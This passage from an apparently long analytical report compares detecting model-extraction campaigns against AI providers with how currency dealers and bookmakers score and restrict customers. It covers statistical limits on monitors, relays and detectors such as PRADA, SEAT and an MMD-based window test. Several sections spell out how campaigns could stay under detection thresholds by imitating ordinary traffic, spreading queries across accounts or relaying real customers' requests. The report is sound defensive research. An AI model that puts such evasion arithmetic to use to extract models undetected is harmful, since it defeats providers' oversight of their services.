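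Other evidence can make the group detectable again. Iannucci and colleagues show that combining M independent signals of equal strength divides the limits by √M, so four signals would halve them. The gain was smaller in their data on 26 known influence operations, partly because different members of an operation took part in different activities.

In almost every case in the same data, the methods found a group more tightly connected than chance would explain, but in many cases that group wasn't the operation, so a suspicious cluster isn't enough to identify one. The share of cases that counted as easy to detect ranged from 36% to 84%, depending on how much synchronised activity the researchers attributed to chance.

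### The benign-coordination barrier

Khilar applies this kind of reasoning to model extraction where a provider has failed to link the accounts and can only examine their queries. A monitor that looks for unusually coordinated groups will find some every week because of benign coordination, such as a class doing the same homework.

If the monitor scores every group by how distinctive it is, the benign-coordination barrier is the score that the most distinctive group of ordinary users reaches in only a share *a* of weeks. The monitor detects a campaign only if the campaign scores above this barrier. Khilar sets out four propositions about the barrier. They are standard statistical arguments, useful mainly for deciding what a provider should measure.

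#### Law matching

Some campaigns might behave exactly like a group of ordinary users. Say that such a group turns up in a share g of ordinary weeks. No test can distinguish those weeks from weeks with the campaign, so it has to raise the alarm equally often in both. If it catches the campaign with probability r, it raises a false alarm in at least g × r of ordinary weeks. To keep false alarms below a, it must accept

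detection rate ≤ a/g.

With a = 1% and a matching group in one week out of five, the test can catch at most 5% of campaigns. If a matching group is always present, it can catch at most 1%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. If a matching group appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict how many campaigns the test can catch.

#### More benign groups raise the bar

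The more groups ordinary users form, the more distinctive the most distinctive one will usually be. If they form G groups in an average week, with independent scores, the monitor has to set its threshold so that only about a/G of benign groups score above it. With a = 1%, a campaign has to outrank 99% of benign groups to be flagged if there is one group a week, and all but one in 5,000 if there are 50. If the scores followed a bell curve, going from one group to 50 would raise the threshold from 2.3 to 3.5 standard deviations above the average.

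In a simulation with 100 accounts, Khilar found that a single tight cluster of ordinary users prevented detection of the simulated attacks, because the cluster scored several times higher than they did. Real chat logs supported the formula less well. The threshold of Khilar's main statistic stayed roughly flat as the population grew, so the proposition is at best a qualitative guide.

#### A positive gap buys time

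If a persistent campaign changes the weekly scores at all, a provider can add up the evidence from week to week. The average wait is about ln(1/a)/D weeks, the same formula as for single accounts but with weeks in place of queries. Here D is the divergence between weekly scores with and without the campaign.

If scores follow a bell curve, a campaign that raises the average by one standard deviation gives D = 1/2 and takes about 9 weeks to detect. A campaign that raises it by half a standard deviation gives D = 1/8 and takes 37 weeks. Imitating ordinary users imperfectly therefore delays detection but does not prevent it, as long as the campaign continues and the provider's model of ordinary weeks stays accurate.

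#### The square-root law

Suppose at least a share c of a campaign's queries must be on a topic that makes up a smaller share p of ordinary queries. The least detectable campaign matches ordinary traffic in everything but that share, so the two-outcome formula given earlier gives its divergence per query, D. If the campaign sends N queries a week, a tester who knows which accounts to watch needs at least ln(1/a)/(N × D) weeks on average.

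Turned around, this limits how much a campaign can take without being noticed. Over n queries, it can include only about

√[2p(1 − p) n ln(1/a)]

on-topic queries beyond the pn that ordinary users would send anyway. Khilar's example is a campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, or 19,680 in all. Ordinary users would include about 291 mathematical queries in that many, and the campaign can add about 51. The square root comes from chance variation. The number of mathematical queries in ordinary traffic of this size has a standard deviation of about 17, and 51 is three times that. With four times as many queries, the campaign could add only twice as many extra ones.

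The smallest of the three campaigns that Anthropic first described had 150,000 exchanges. By this formula, a campaign of that size could add about 140 mathematical queries to the 2,220 that ordinary users would send in as many exchanges, which is very little for a distiller who wants mostly mathematics.

A real provider can't run this ideal test because it doesn't know which accounts to watch. Khilar also considers a monitor that can see what type of user each account resembles but not who is behind it. About 0.25% of accounts in the chat log concentrated on mathematics, which would be 250 in a population of 100,000. Roughly 14 adversarial accounts could join them for twelve weeks without being noticeable, even if all 14 worked only on mathematics. The number that could hide this way grows with the square root of the population.

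### Delay or invisibility

If an adversarial account keeps behaving differently from ordinary ones, a test will eventually detect it, but the user may have finished by then. The harmful tasks that Sun and colleagues split into innocent-looking requests took about four requests each, and few tests could reach a conclusion that quickly without very strong evidence. Distillers need far more answers, which gives a test more evidence. Even so, the accounts in the first three campaigns Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. A test would probably catch an account that spent half of those exchanges on one rare topic, but an account that spent 3% on it would, on average, stop before the test raised an alarm. The evidence would then help detect the user's next account only if the provider could link the two.

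If an adversarial account behaves exactly like an ordinary one, more data doesn't help to tell them apart. The provider can catch more adversarial accounts only by flagging more of the ordinary users who behave in the same way. For some simple models, an attacker may always be able to imitate ordinary use well enough to pass any practical test. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for models no more complex than a modest decision tree, no efficient defence based on watching queries can both stop extraction and let ordinary clients use the model freely. The proof doesn't cover large language models.

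Whether two accounts look identical also depends on what the provider measures. Two customers may ask about the same topics in the same proportions but differ in their timing, payment details or network addresses. Each additional kind of evidence can increase D and never reduces it, as long as the provider also knows how ordinary users look on that measure. A provider that uses such evidence may therefore detect adversaries faster than queries alone would allow.

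### Why relays may be invisible

A relay passes on requests from real customers, so it doesn't have to imitate ordinary users. The campaigns in Khilar's experiments had a limited supply of queries that were both useful and convincingly ordinary, whereas a relay receives new ones every day. A relay can also keep each account's volume low. In one reported case, accounts averaged about six requests a day. If someone keeps the answers to train a rival model, the harm happens after the provider has replied, so the queries may show no trace of it.

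If a relay's accounts produce the same traffic as groups of ordinary users who are present every week, law matching applies with g = 1. No test based on queries alone can then catch the relay more often than it raises false alarms.

This conclusion assumes that the relay's traffic has the same joint distribution as ordinary traffic. Even if every request is genuine, the combination of requests within each account, their order, and the relationship between accounts must also look ordinary. An account that mixes the conversations of many customers might jump between subjects, languages and writing styles more than one person would. A relay that passes on only the most valuable requests would have an unusual mix of topics. Khilar names both possibilities and calls simulating a relay the most important experiment still to do.

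The port-scan study suggests that mixed traffic can stand out, since most of the harmless machines its test flagged were crawlers and proxies. But many legitimate API customers are businesses whose apps send requests from thousands of people through one account, so a test that looked for mixed traffic could flag them along with relays. The provider would have to tell the two apart, perhaps by checking who the customer is and whether it runs the app it claims to run.

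## How dealers and bookmakers profile and restrict customers

Unlike AI providers, currency dealers and bookmakers can score customers by how the market price moves after each trade or bet. They use the scores to decide whom to serve and on what terms.

### Scoring a customer by later prices

Suppose a client buys euros from a dealer at $1.1002, and ten seconds later the mid-market price is $1.1005. The ten-second markout, or price move in the client's favour, is $0.0003 per euro, which is a loss of $300 per million euros for a dealer who hasn't yet covered the trade. If the price had fallen to $1.1000, the markout would be minus $200 per million. A single markout means little because prices also move by chance, so the dealer averages over many trades. Repeating the calculation for several time intervals gives a curve for each client. A curve that rises within a fraction of a second may belong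 to someone who spots price changes before the dealer has updated its quotes, while one that rises over hours may belong to someone with good research.

*Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) plots such curves for two clients of a currency broker on one day in July 2022. More than half of one client's trades exposed the broker to a loss in under half a second. The other client's typical trade was still unprofitable for the client to close after ten seconds, where the plot ends. All else being equal, the broker would prefer the second client.

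They call a trade toxic if the client could have closed it at a profit at some point within a set window. Among 462,023 trades by six clients over four months, 6.6% became toxic within one second, 58.4% within 30 seconds and 71.0% within 70. The later figures don't mean that most clients were well informed. A price that moves at random will sooner or later move by more than the spread, and the share of trades that become toxic within G seconds is then

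2 × [1 − Φ(s/(σ√G))],

where s is the spread, σ is the typical size of a one-second price change, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Fitted to the 10-second figure of 38.2%, the formula gives 61% at 30 seconds and 74% at 70, slightly more than in the data. At one second it gives only 0.6%, a tenth of the true figure. Clients who react quickly to new prices could explain part of that gap, and so could sudden price jumps, which the formula ignores.

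Brokers want to predict whether a trade will turn toxic before deciding what to do with it. Cartea and colleagues built a neural network for this that updates as soon as each trade's outcome is known. It uses 183 measurements, including the state of the market, the client's current position and the share of the client's past trades that were toxic. They measured how often it rated a random toxic trade as riskier than a random harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. With a 30-second window, the network scored 62.5%, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) 56.8%, and logistic regression 50.0%.

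Cartea and colleagues found that, for the busiest client, the model's predictive ability fell by nearly 20% without client-specific information. But a client's average past toxicity, which they used to represent the common practice of rating clients instead of trades, predicted little better than chance. The same client sends both harmless and toxic trades, and whether a trade is toxic depends a lot on the state of the market.

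The broker in this study accepts every client. It keeps the trades that look harmless and offsets the others in the wider market, passing the risk to someone else. In a simulation on the historical data, this strategy earned the most when the broker used the neural network's predictions, although the simulation ignored how the broker's own trades would affect prices. A broker may even want to keep an informed client, because it can use the client's trades to predict where the price is heading. An AI provider has no market where it can pass on a suspicious request.

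### The dispute over VPIN

On an anonymous exchange, a dealer can't keep a curve for each client and can only try to estimate how much informed trading there is in the market as a whole. The best-known attempt is VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, which Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) defend in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, estimates how much of each bucket was initiated by buyers and how much by sellers, and averages the imbalance over recent buckets. A bucket of 1,000 contracts, with 700 initiated by buyers and 300 by sellers, has an imbalance of 40%. The idea is that informed traders all trade in the same direction, while other traders' orders tend to cancel out.

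VPIN became famous because of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. O'Hara said that the measure had reached historic levels an hour or more beforehand. *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2014), the critique that prompted the defence, found that it reached its record only after the crash. Their further reply, *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), found that VPIN had been higher than it was when the crash began on 26 earlier days for one version of the measure and 49 for another, or 4.3% and 8.1% of the days in their sample. They also point out that percentiles can mislead. VPIN has about 50 readings a day, so a level that only 1% of readings exceed can still be exceeded on about 3% of days, or eight times a year.

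Their deeper objection is to how VPIN separates buying from selling. The newer version infers the split from price changes, so it counts a large price move as lopsided trading. Volatile markets tend to stay volatile, so VPIN predicts volatility partly because it reflects recent volatility. Once Andersen and Bondarenko controlled for current volatility and trading volume, VPIN added nothing to the forecast. They also report that classifying trades one at a time is more accurate, and that perfectly accurate classification reverses the original results.

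Easley and colleagues reply that they don't advocate the method the critics attacked, and that independent research supports VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko answer that a co-author of López de Prado worked on both of the main supporting studies, and that none of this research compares VPIN with simpler predictors. The critics have the better case on the missing comparison, since a warning measure is of little use unless it predicts better than recent price swings do. An API provider could make the same mistake by relying on a score for coordinated accounts that rises whenever its service is busy.

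### Last look

Currency dealers also protect themselves on individual trades. Many send prices to a large number of clients at once, and these prices are invitations to trade rather than firm offers. When a client asks to trade, the dealer takes a "last look" before accepting. GFXC (2021), draft guidance from a committee of central banks and market participants, describes two checks. The first is for practical problems, such as insufficient credit. The second compares the quoted price with the current one, and the dealer rejects the trade if the difference exceeds a set tolerance.

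Suppose a dealer offers euros at $1.1000 with a tolerance of $0.0002, and the market price has risen to $1.1003 by the time a client's request to buy arrives. The dealer would lose money by selling at the old price, so it refuses. With a symmetric check, it would also refuse if the price had fallen to $1.0997, even though it would gain from the trade. With an asymmetric check, it would accept and keep the gain, although some dealers pass the better price on to the client.

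Last look protects dealers from clients who exploit outdated prices, without the dealer having to identify them. In principle this allows a narrower spread than in Glosten and Milgrom's model, where every quote is firm. A rejected client loses the quoted price and may have to accept a worse one elsewhere. The rejected request also reveals what the client wants to do, and an unscrupulous dealer could trade on that knowledge.

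The conduct rules deal mainly with this last problem. Under Principle 17 of the FX Global Code, a dealer should not use last look to gather information when it does not intend to accept the trade. In an update, GFXC (2017) added that dealers should not trade on a client's request while deciding whether to accept it. They may do so only if the client has agreed in advance to an arrangement in which the dealer trades in the market first, passes the whole amount on to the client and takes no market risk. Dealers should also disclose how price moves in either direction affect their decision and how long the decision usually takes.

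Under the guidance, dealers should also be able to give at least a general reason for each rejection. It lists signs of misuse that clients can look for, such as a low acceptance rate, rejections that take longer than acceptances, and prices that move sharply against the client after a rejection. According to FX News Group's *Global Forex Exchange Committee urges fair “last look” process*, the final version calls for dealers to apply last look fairly and predictably. But GFXC's *FX Global Code* (2024), the current edition, is voluntary and imposes no legal obligations. GFXC (2025) describes changes to five of its 55 principles, which concern settlement risk and transparency.

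### Why bookmakers watch prices more than profits

A bookmaker's nearest equivalent to a markout is closing-line value. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), which includes a staff memo on betting limits, defines it as a measure of whether a customer bets at better odds than those on offer when betting closes. If a customer takes odds of 2.10, meaning a return of $2.10 for each dollar staked, and the odds close at 2.00, the closing-line value is 2.10 ÷ 2.00 − 1, or 5%. If the closing odds were fair, this would be the customer's expected profit per dollar staked. Closing odds include the bookmaker's margin, so a careful calculation uses odds with the margin removed.

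Closing odds are a good benchmark because they reflect late news and all earlier bets. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, compared the average closing odds for 479,440 football matches with the results. They grouped outcomes by the probability the odds implied and found that the actual frequency rose almost linearly with it. The implied probabilities were too high by a roughly constant three to six percentage points, which they attribute to the bookmakers' commission.

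A bookmaker could simply wait and see who wins, but that takes a very long time. Suppose a skilled bettor makes an average profit of 3% of the amount staked. The result of each bet varies far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 1 per unit staked, since an even-money bet either doubles the stake or loses it. The uncertainty in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of bets. For the average to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, the bookmaker needs

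n = (2 × standard deviation ÷ average)²

bets, which is (2 × 1 ÷ 0.03)², or about 4,400. Now suppose that the same bettor's closing-line value also averages 3% but has a standard deviation of only 5%. The calculation becomes (2 × 0.05 ÷ 0.03)², or about 11 bets. Someone who places ten bets a week would reach the first total after more than eight years and the second in just over a week. These figures are illustrative, and a different standard deviation would change them a great deal.

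Price is so much more informative because it doesn't depend on the result of the match. The sequential test in the previous section gives the same ratio: with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would need an average of about 10,200 bets to detect this bettor from profits and 26 from prices. If the bookmaker only wants to tell the bettor apart from an ordinary customer, who loses 5% on average, the gap widens from three points to eight, and about 625 results or two prices are enough.

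Closing-line value also has weaknesses. In a small market, the closing odds may be inaccurate because few people bet on it. A bookmaker that lowers its odds in response to a customer's bet may credit that customer with predicting the change. Several bets on one match are weaker evidence than the same number on different matches. The general lesson still applies to AI providers, who should prefer signals that depend little on luck.

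### Other signs, and how bookmakers respond

Bookmakers don't publish their scoring rules. In April 2025 the Massachusetts regulator asked its licensed operators which data and calculations they use to limit customers, and whether they use AI, but it promised to keep the answers confidential. The weights bookmakers give to other signals are unknown, but the reasons for watching those signals are fairly clear.

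A customer's choice of bets can suggest that they know more than the bookmaker. Thousands of people bet on the winner of a major football match, and the bookmaker sets those odds with care. It knows much less about the number of corners in a lower-division game, so a customer who seeks out such bets may be better informed. The same may be true of a customer who bets when odds are least reliable, which is just after the bookmaker publishes them or in the minutes after a team announces that its best player is injured. Stake size can also help identify professionals. Most casual bettors choose round sums they can afford, while a professional may stake the maximum every time or an exact amount from a formula. Several accounts that place the same bet from one device or network address may belong to one person trying to get around a limit.

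All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A supporter of a small club may bet on small matches, and a family may share an internet connection. This is presumably why bookmakers combine several signs.

A bookmaker's mildest response is to stop sending a customer free bets and other promotions, which makes sense when the customer bets only to collect them. The most common formal restriction is a lower stake factor, the percentage of the normal maximum bet that a customer may place. If the normal maximum is $1,000, a customer with a stake factor of 5% can bet at most $50. Bookmakers can also block a customer from particular markets, refuse all bets while leaving the account open, or close the account.

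### An experiment with real money

Kaunitz and colleagues found out how quickly bookmakers respond. They bet on football using the bookmakers' own odds, without trying to predict results better than the bookmakers did. They averaged the odds from up to 32 bookmakers, converted the average into a probability, and subtracted five percentage points to allow for the bookmakers' margin and leave some profit. They bet whenever a bookmaker offered better odds than this reduced probability justified. For example, average odds of 2.00 gave a probability of 50%, reduced to 45%, so they would bet if any bookmaker offered more than 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.22.

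| Stage | Bets | Reported return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation on odds one to five hours before the match, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Live odds, imaginary money, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Live odds, real money, 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

In the simulation on closing odds, random bets at the best available prices would have lost 3.3%. In the last stage, an operator placed $50 bets over five months and made $957.50, which is 7.2% of 265 full stakes, not 8.5%. The difference would make sense if bookmakers had cut some stakes below $50, because the same profit would then be a larger percentage of the money staked.

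Bookmakers began limiting Kaunitz and colleagues within months of their first real bet. One bookmaker would accept no more than $1.25, and two others capped bets at between $10 and $12. Some asked for a "manual inspection" before accepting a bet, a practice much like last look. The researchers gave up because they could no longer place enough of the bets their method identified.

The bookmakers could not have been confident from the results that these customers would go on winning. Even with the 407 imaginary bets included, the profit was only 1.34 standard deviations above what random betting would be expected to produce, and random betting would do at least that well about one time in 11. But the bookmakers could have recognized the strategy from the prices, because every bet was at odds well above the market average. They didn't explain their decisions, so the claim that they acted on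 price is an inference, but it fits the arithmetic above.

These bettors also had no special knowledge of football. About 30% of the attractive odds on their screen had gone by the time they checked the bookmaker's site, which suggests that bookmakers were slow to update many of them. But a customer who exploits pricing mistakes costs the bookmaker as much as one with inside knowledge. The experiment covered only one group's accounts, so it can't show how often bookmakers restrict such bettors or how many others they restrict by mistake.

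### What the regulators found

In early 2025 the UK Gambling Commission asked large online bookmakers for a year's records on almost 15 million active accounts, most of the British market. *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, reports that bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of those accounts, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons, which exclude checks for money laundering or problem gambling.

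| Restriction | Share of all active accounts | Share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower stake factor | 2.68% | 62.17% |
| Account closed | 2.23% | 51.69% |
| All bets refused, account left open | 0.83% | 19.15% |
| Limits in some markets only | 0.25% | 5.72% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many customers had their stakes cut before the bookmaker closed the account. According to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*, almost 60% of the customers with a lower stake factor could place a tenth or less of the bet they wanted, and under 14% could place half or more.

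Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. The other restricted accounts, around 340,000, were losing money. These figures imply that bookmakers restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of the rest.

The fact that 53% of restricted customers were losing doesn't show how many were restricted in error, because profit is a poor guide to skill. After 100 even-money bets, a bettor with a 3% edge still has nearly a 40% chance of being behind, and an ordinary bettor who loses 5% on average has about a 30% chance of being ahead. Some losing customers may have been skilled but unlucky, or betting mainly to collect promotions. Others were probably ordinary customers whose habits looked suspicious. The regulator's figures can't separate these groups because they record who was winning, but not why the bookmaker acted.

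Bettors report far more restrictions. In Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, 31.9% of almost 10,000 respondents reported a restriction on at least one account in the previous year, up from 25.6% in 2023. Readers of a racing newspaper who answer a survey about betting are not a random sample. Many also hold accounts with several bookmakers, so they have several chances of being restricted. Even so, the rate among the keenest bettors can be much higher than the 4% across all customers.

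The Massachusetts inquiry found that customers who regularly beat the closing odds were more likely to have a reduced limit, while those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to have VIP status. On average, operators had limited 0.64% of accounts by December 2024, fewer than the roughly 1% that betting companies had claimed, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. This isn't directly comparable with the British 4.31%, because the British figure includes closed accounts and the Massachusetts request covered all registered customers, many of whom may rarely bet.

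As in Britain, the limits were tight. About 70% of the limited customers could bet less than a quarter of the normal maximum, and 13% could bet less than a hundredth of it. When the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked for the same customers' records about six months later, most of the limits hadn't changed, even where the customer's closing-line value had changed substantially. Bookmakers may be right to distrust a sudden improvement in behaviour, since a customer could fake it to get a limit lifted. But if they rarely review limits, customers who were limited by mistake will usually stay limited.

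### The dispute over fairness

British bookmakers can legally turn away customers who win. They can't discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, but being a successful gambler isn't a protected characteristic. According to Wiggin, there is no right to bet. The government's recent review of gambling law didn't change this, and SBC News (2025) reports that the regulator still accepts that operators may manage their liabilities.

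Bookmakers defend limits as a form of risk management. According to Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks*, a Massachusetts official told the state's regulator in 2024 that limits also protect the integrity of sport, because very large bets could influence the outcome of a game. Shin's model also implies that if bookmakers had to accept every bet from informed customers, they would compensate by offering everyone else worse odds, though none of the regulators' figures show how much worse.

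Bettors object that a bookmaker advertises odds to the public and then refuses to honour them for anyone who chooses well. Kaunitz and colleagues compare this to a shop advertising goods it doesn't intend to sell, which is illegal in several countries. One bettors' advocate, quoted in Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*, made the same complaint, saying "They priced it. I'm buying the product they offered to me". Raising limits for people who lose strengthens the objection, since it is harder to describe as risk control.

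The British regulator worries that restrictions may push customers towards illegal bookmakers or into betting through other people's accounts. Betting through other people's accounts makes crime and match-fixing harder to detect. Restrictions meant to keep out informed customers can therefore leave a bookmaker knowing less about who its customers are.

#### A right to an explanation

Massachusetts lets bookmakers limit customers but requires them to tell customers when and why they do so. *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that the state's regulator voted for the requirement in December 2025 and was the first in the United States to consider one. The rule took effect on 1 June 2026 and gives bookmakers 48 hours to send the customer a specific reason, according to BettingInMA. It also covers existing limits and limits carried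 over from another state. InGame reports that the regulator plans to audit the notices.

The rule doesn't cover closed accounts, so a bookmaker could avoid explaining a limit by closing the account instead, which would leave the customer worse off. The regulator has said it will follow up if this becomes widespread. Giving customers a specific reason for a limit may also teach skilled bettors what to hide, although most of them already know that bookmakers watch the closing odds.

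According to *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025), a consultant to the regulator thought the best solution would be to increase competition by admitting betting exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that cater to skilled bettors. On an exchange, customers bet against each other and the operator takes a commission, so the operator has much less reason to care who wins.

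#### A right to a minimum bet

Several Australian states go further and require bookmakers to accept bets up to a certain size on horse races. In New South Wales, the rule applies to bookmakers with at least $5 million in turnover on thoroughbred racing (NSW Government, 2017). They must accept at least one bet from each customer to win up to $2,000 on a city race or $1,000 elsewhere, with lower amounts for bets that a horse will finish among the leaders. The government justified the rule as giving bettors "a fair go" and noted that bookmakers at the racecourse already followed it. Racing Victoria sets the same amounts.

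The limit applies to what the customer can win, as the WA Government's *Minimum bet limits* shows for Western Australia. At odds of 5.00, a customer must stake $500 to win $2,000. The bookmaker's maximum loss on the bet is therefore the same whatever the odds.

Queensland extended its rules in July 2025. According to Racing Queensland's *RQ updates Minimum Bet Limits conditions* (2025), bookmakers there must now accept bets to win up to $1,000 on city greyhound and harness races. If a customer asks for a bet above the limit, the bookmaker can no longer reject it entirely and must accept the part up to the limit. Customers may use software to choose a bet and add it to their slip, but bookmakers don't have to accept a bet that software has completed.

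These rules still let bookmakers refuse some bets to protect themselves. Western Australia's guidance, for example, appears to let them refuse several identical or similar bets from one network address, and bets paid for partly with a promotion. Without an exception for linked bets, someone with ten accounts could win ten times the minimum. According to the WA Government, a customer who disagrees with a refusal can ask the bookmaker for its reason and then complain to the regulator.

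A bookmaker can guarantee every customer a minimum bet because it knows in advance the most it can lose. An AI provider would find it much harder to guarantee every customer a minimum level of service, because even a few answers can do serious harm and it can't know the limit of that harm in advance.

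## Experiments on detecting model extraction from queries

An AI provider often has only the queries as evidence of model extraction. Researchers have tested how much queries reveal by mixing known extraction queries into ordinary traffic and measuring how often a detector flags them. The earliest detectors protected image classifiers and examined one account at a time. Two papers from 2026 present detectors for language-model queries that can combine traffic from many accounts.

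### Detectors for a single account

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, presented what they believed was the first general method of detecting extraction from neural networks. For each new image a client sends, PRADA finds the most similar image that the client has already sent and that the model put in the same class, and records the distance between the two. It doesn't try to decide whether any single query is malicious.

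The distances between an ordinary client's queries roughly follow a bell curve. Extraction attacks at the time started from real or random images and generated artificial ones in controlled steps, so certain distances kept recurring. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a number close to 1 for a bell curve and a lower one for other shapes. It raises an alarm if the number falls below a chosen threshold.

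Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on classifiers of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. For digits, it caught two kinds of attack within 140 queries, soon after the attacker switched from real images to artificial ones, and raised no false alarms. For traffic signs, the threshold that gave no false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four but raised many false alarms in a simulation of a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA fails if an attacker spreads the queries over enough clients.

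SEAT, a detector from 2021, flags accounts that send too many similar queries. It measures similarity with a specially trained encoder, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). Liu and colleagues report that, in its original tests, SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of ordinary accounts across 13 sets of images. Attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

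Neither detector works on language-model queries in its original form. When Liu and colleagues tested them on text in 2026, PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users' traffic and 49.0% of attackers', while SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%, so an alarm from either is almost no help in identifying attackers. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA suits attacks that combine original images with artificial ones from a different source. This partly explains its failure on text, since someone extracting a language model may send only natural text.

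Both detectors improved once Liu and colleagues adapted them to text. The adapted versions measured similarity with a modern sentence encoder and raised an alarm when a score was unusually high or unusually low. Flagging both extremes raised SEAT's average detection rate from 33.9% to 78.2%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 7% to 13%. Extraction queries can evidently be either more varied or more alike than ordinary ones.

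*FDINet* (2023), another detector for image classifiers, was a step towards examining groups of clients. According to Khilar, it can check whether two clients are working together.

### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

Liu and colleagues designed their own detector around the idea that extraction changes the overall mix of queries, even when each query looks ordinary. The detector first passes every query through a sentence encoder, which turns text into a point in space so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. It then compares the points in a new window of traffic with points from past ordinary traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For m past queries x and n new queries y,

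MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Here k is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first two sums exclude comparisons of a query with itself. MMD² is the average similarity within past traffic, plus the average similarity within the new window, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

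Suppose pairs of past queries have an average similarity of 0.30. If the new window is ordinary, its queries also have an average similarity of about 0.30 to each other and to past queries, so the result is about 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If the window contains only extraction queries, their average similarity might be 0.50 to each other and 0.20 to past queries, which gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.40.

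The signal weakens quickly when the window also contains ordinary queries. MMD² is the square of the distance between two averages, and an attacker who sends a tenth of the queries moves the window's average only a tenth of the way toward the attacker's own average. A 10% attacker share therefore reduces the signal to a hundredth of its full value, or 0.004 in this example, and a 5% share reduces it to 0.001. A larger window helps because it reduces random variation.

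The detector needs no examples of attacks to set its threshold. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches and chose the score that only 5% of the comparisons exceeded. The detector then compares each new window with 20 past batches and raises an alarm if the average score is above the threshold. Averaging removes much of the random variation, which reduced the false-positive rate from 5.3% with a single past batch to 0.3% with 20.

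#### Results on 14 pairs of datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 attacker–normal pairs, each combining one kind of extraction query with one kind of ordinary query. One pair combines questions designed to extract medical knowledge with medical questions from real chatbot users. Another combines reading-comprehension questions wrapped in an extraction template with the same kind of questions without the template. In the other 12 pairs, the extraction queries come from encyclopedia text and the ordinary ones from standard datasets, such as film reviews and news stories. Each window held 1,500 queries, so an attacker share of 5% means 75 extraction queries.

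| Method | False-positive rate | Detection at 5% attacker share | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
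| CAP, adapted | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of ordinary traffic, and pseudo-class energy measures how far they lie from clusters of ordinary queries. DATE is a general detector of unusual text. CAP was originally a defence that alters the model's answers, and the adapted version uses only its measure of how widely the queries are spread.

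Mahalanobis distance did better than MMD at a 5% attacker share, but it flagged 14.2% of ordinary windows. A provider that tested one window an hour would get more than three false alarms a day from it, compared with one every two weeks from MMD. Part of MMD's advantage comes from averaging over 20 past batches. With only one batch, it still caught 56.4% of windows with a 5% attacker share and raised fewer false alarms than any other method in the table.

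The 59% is an average of very uneven results. At a 5% share, MMD caught every window with templated prompts, but only 4% of windows in two pairs that mixed encyclopedia text with reading-comprehension questions. On five of the pairs, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate at the same share from 1.2% to 74.4%. Accounts in Anthropic's first three campaigns averaged fewer than 750 queries, so a provider would have to pool several accounts to fill a 1,500-query window, and any ordinary accounts among them would dilute the signal.

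The detector also needs clean records of ordinary traffic, which a provider can't be sure it has. When attackers had written 5% of the queries in those records, the detector flagged 62.7% of windows that contained no extraction. The contaminated batches still resembled each other, which kept the threshold low, but clean windows no longer resembled them.

An alarm applies to the whole window, so if the window contains traffic from many accounts, the provider still has to work out which of them are responsible.

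### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar's monitor also tries to identify the accounts. It looks for a group of accounts whose interests differ from the usual in the same direction, even if each member sends a normal number of queries.

The monitor examines one week of traffic at a time. It uses a sentence encoder to summarise what each account asked about, and subtracts what the previous four weeks would lead it to expect. Suppose there were only three topics. Account A devotes 30 percentage points more than usual to mathematics, 20 fewer to programming and 10 fewer to cooking. For account B the figures are 15 more, 10 fewer and 5 fewer. B's departure from the usual is half as large as A's but has exactly the same direction. The agreement between two accounts a and b is

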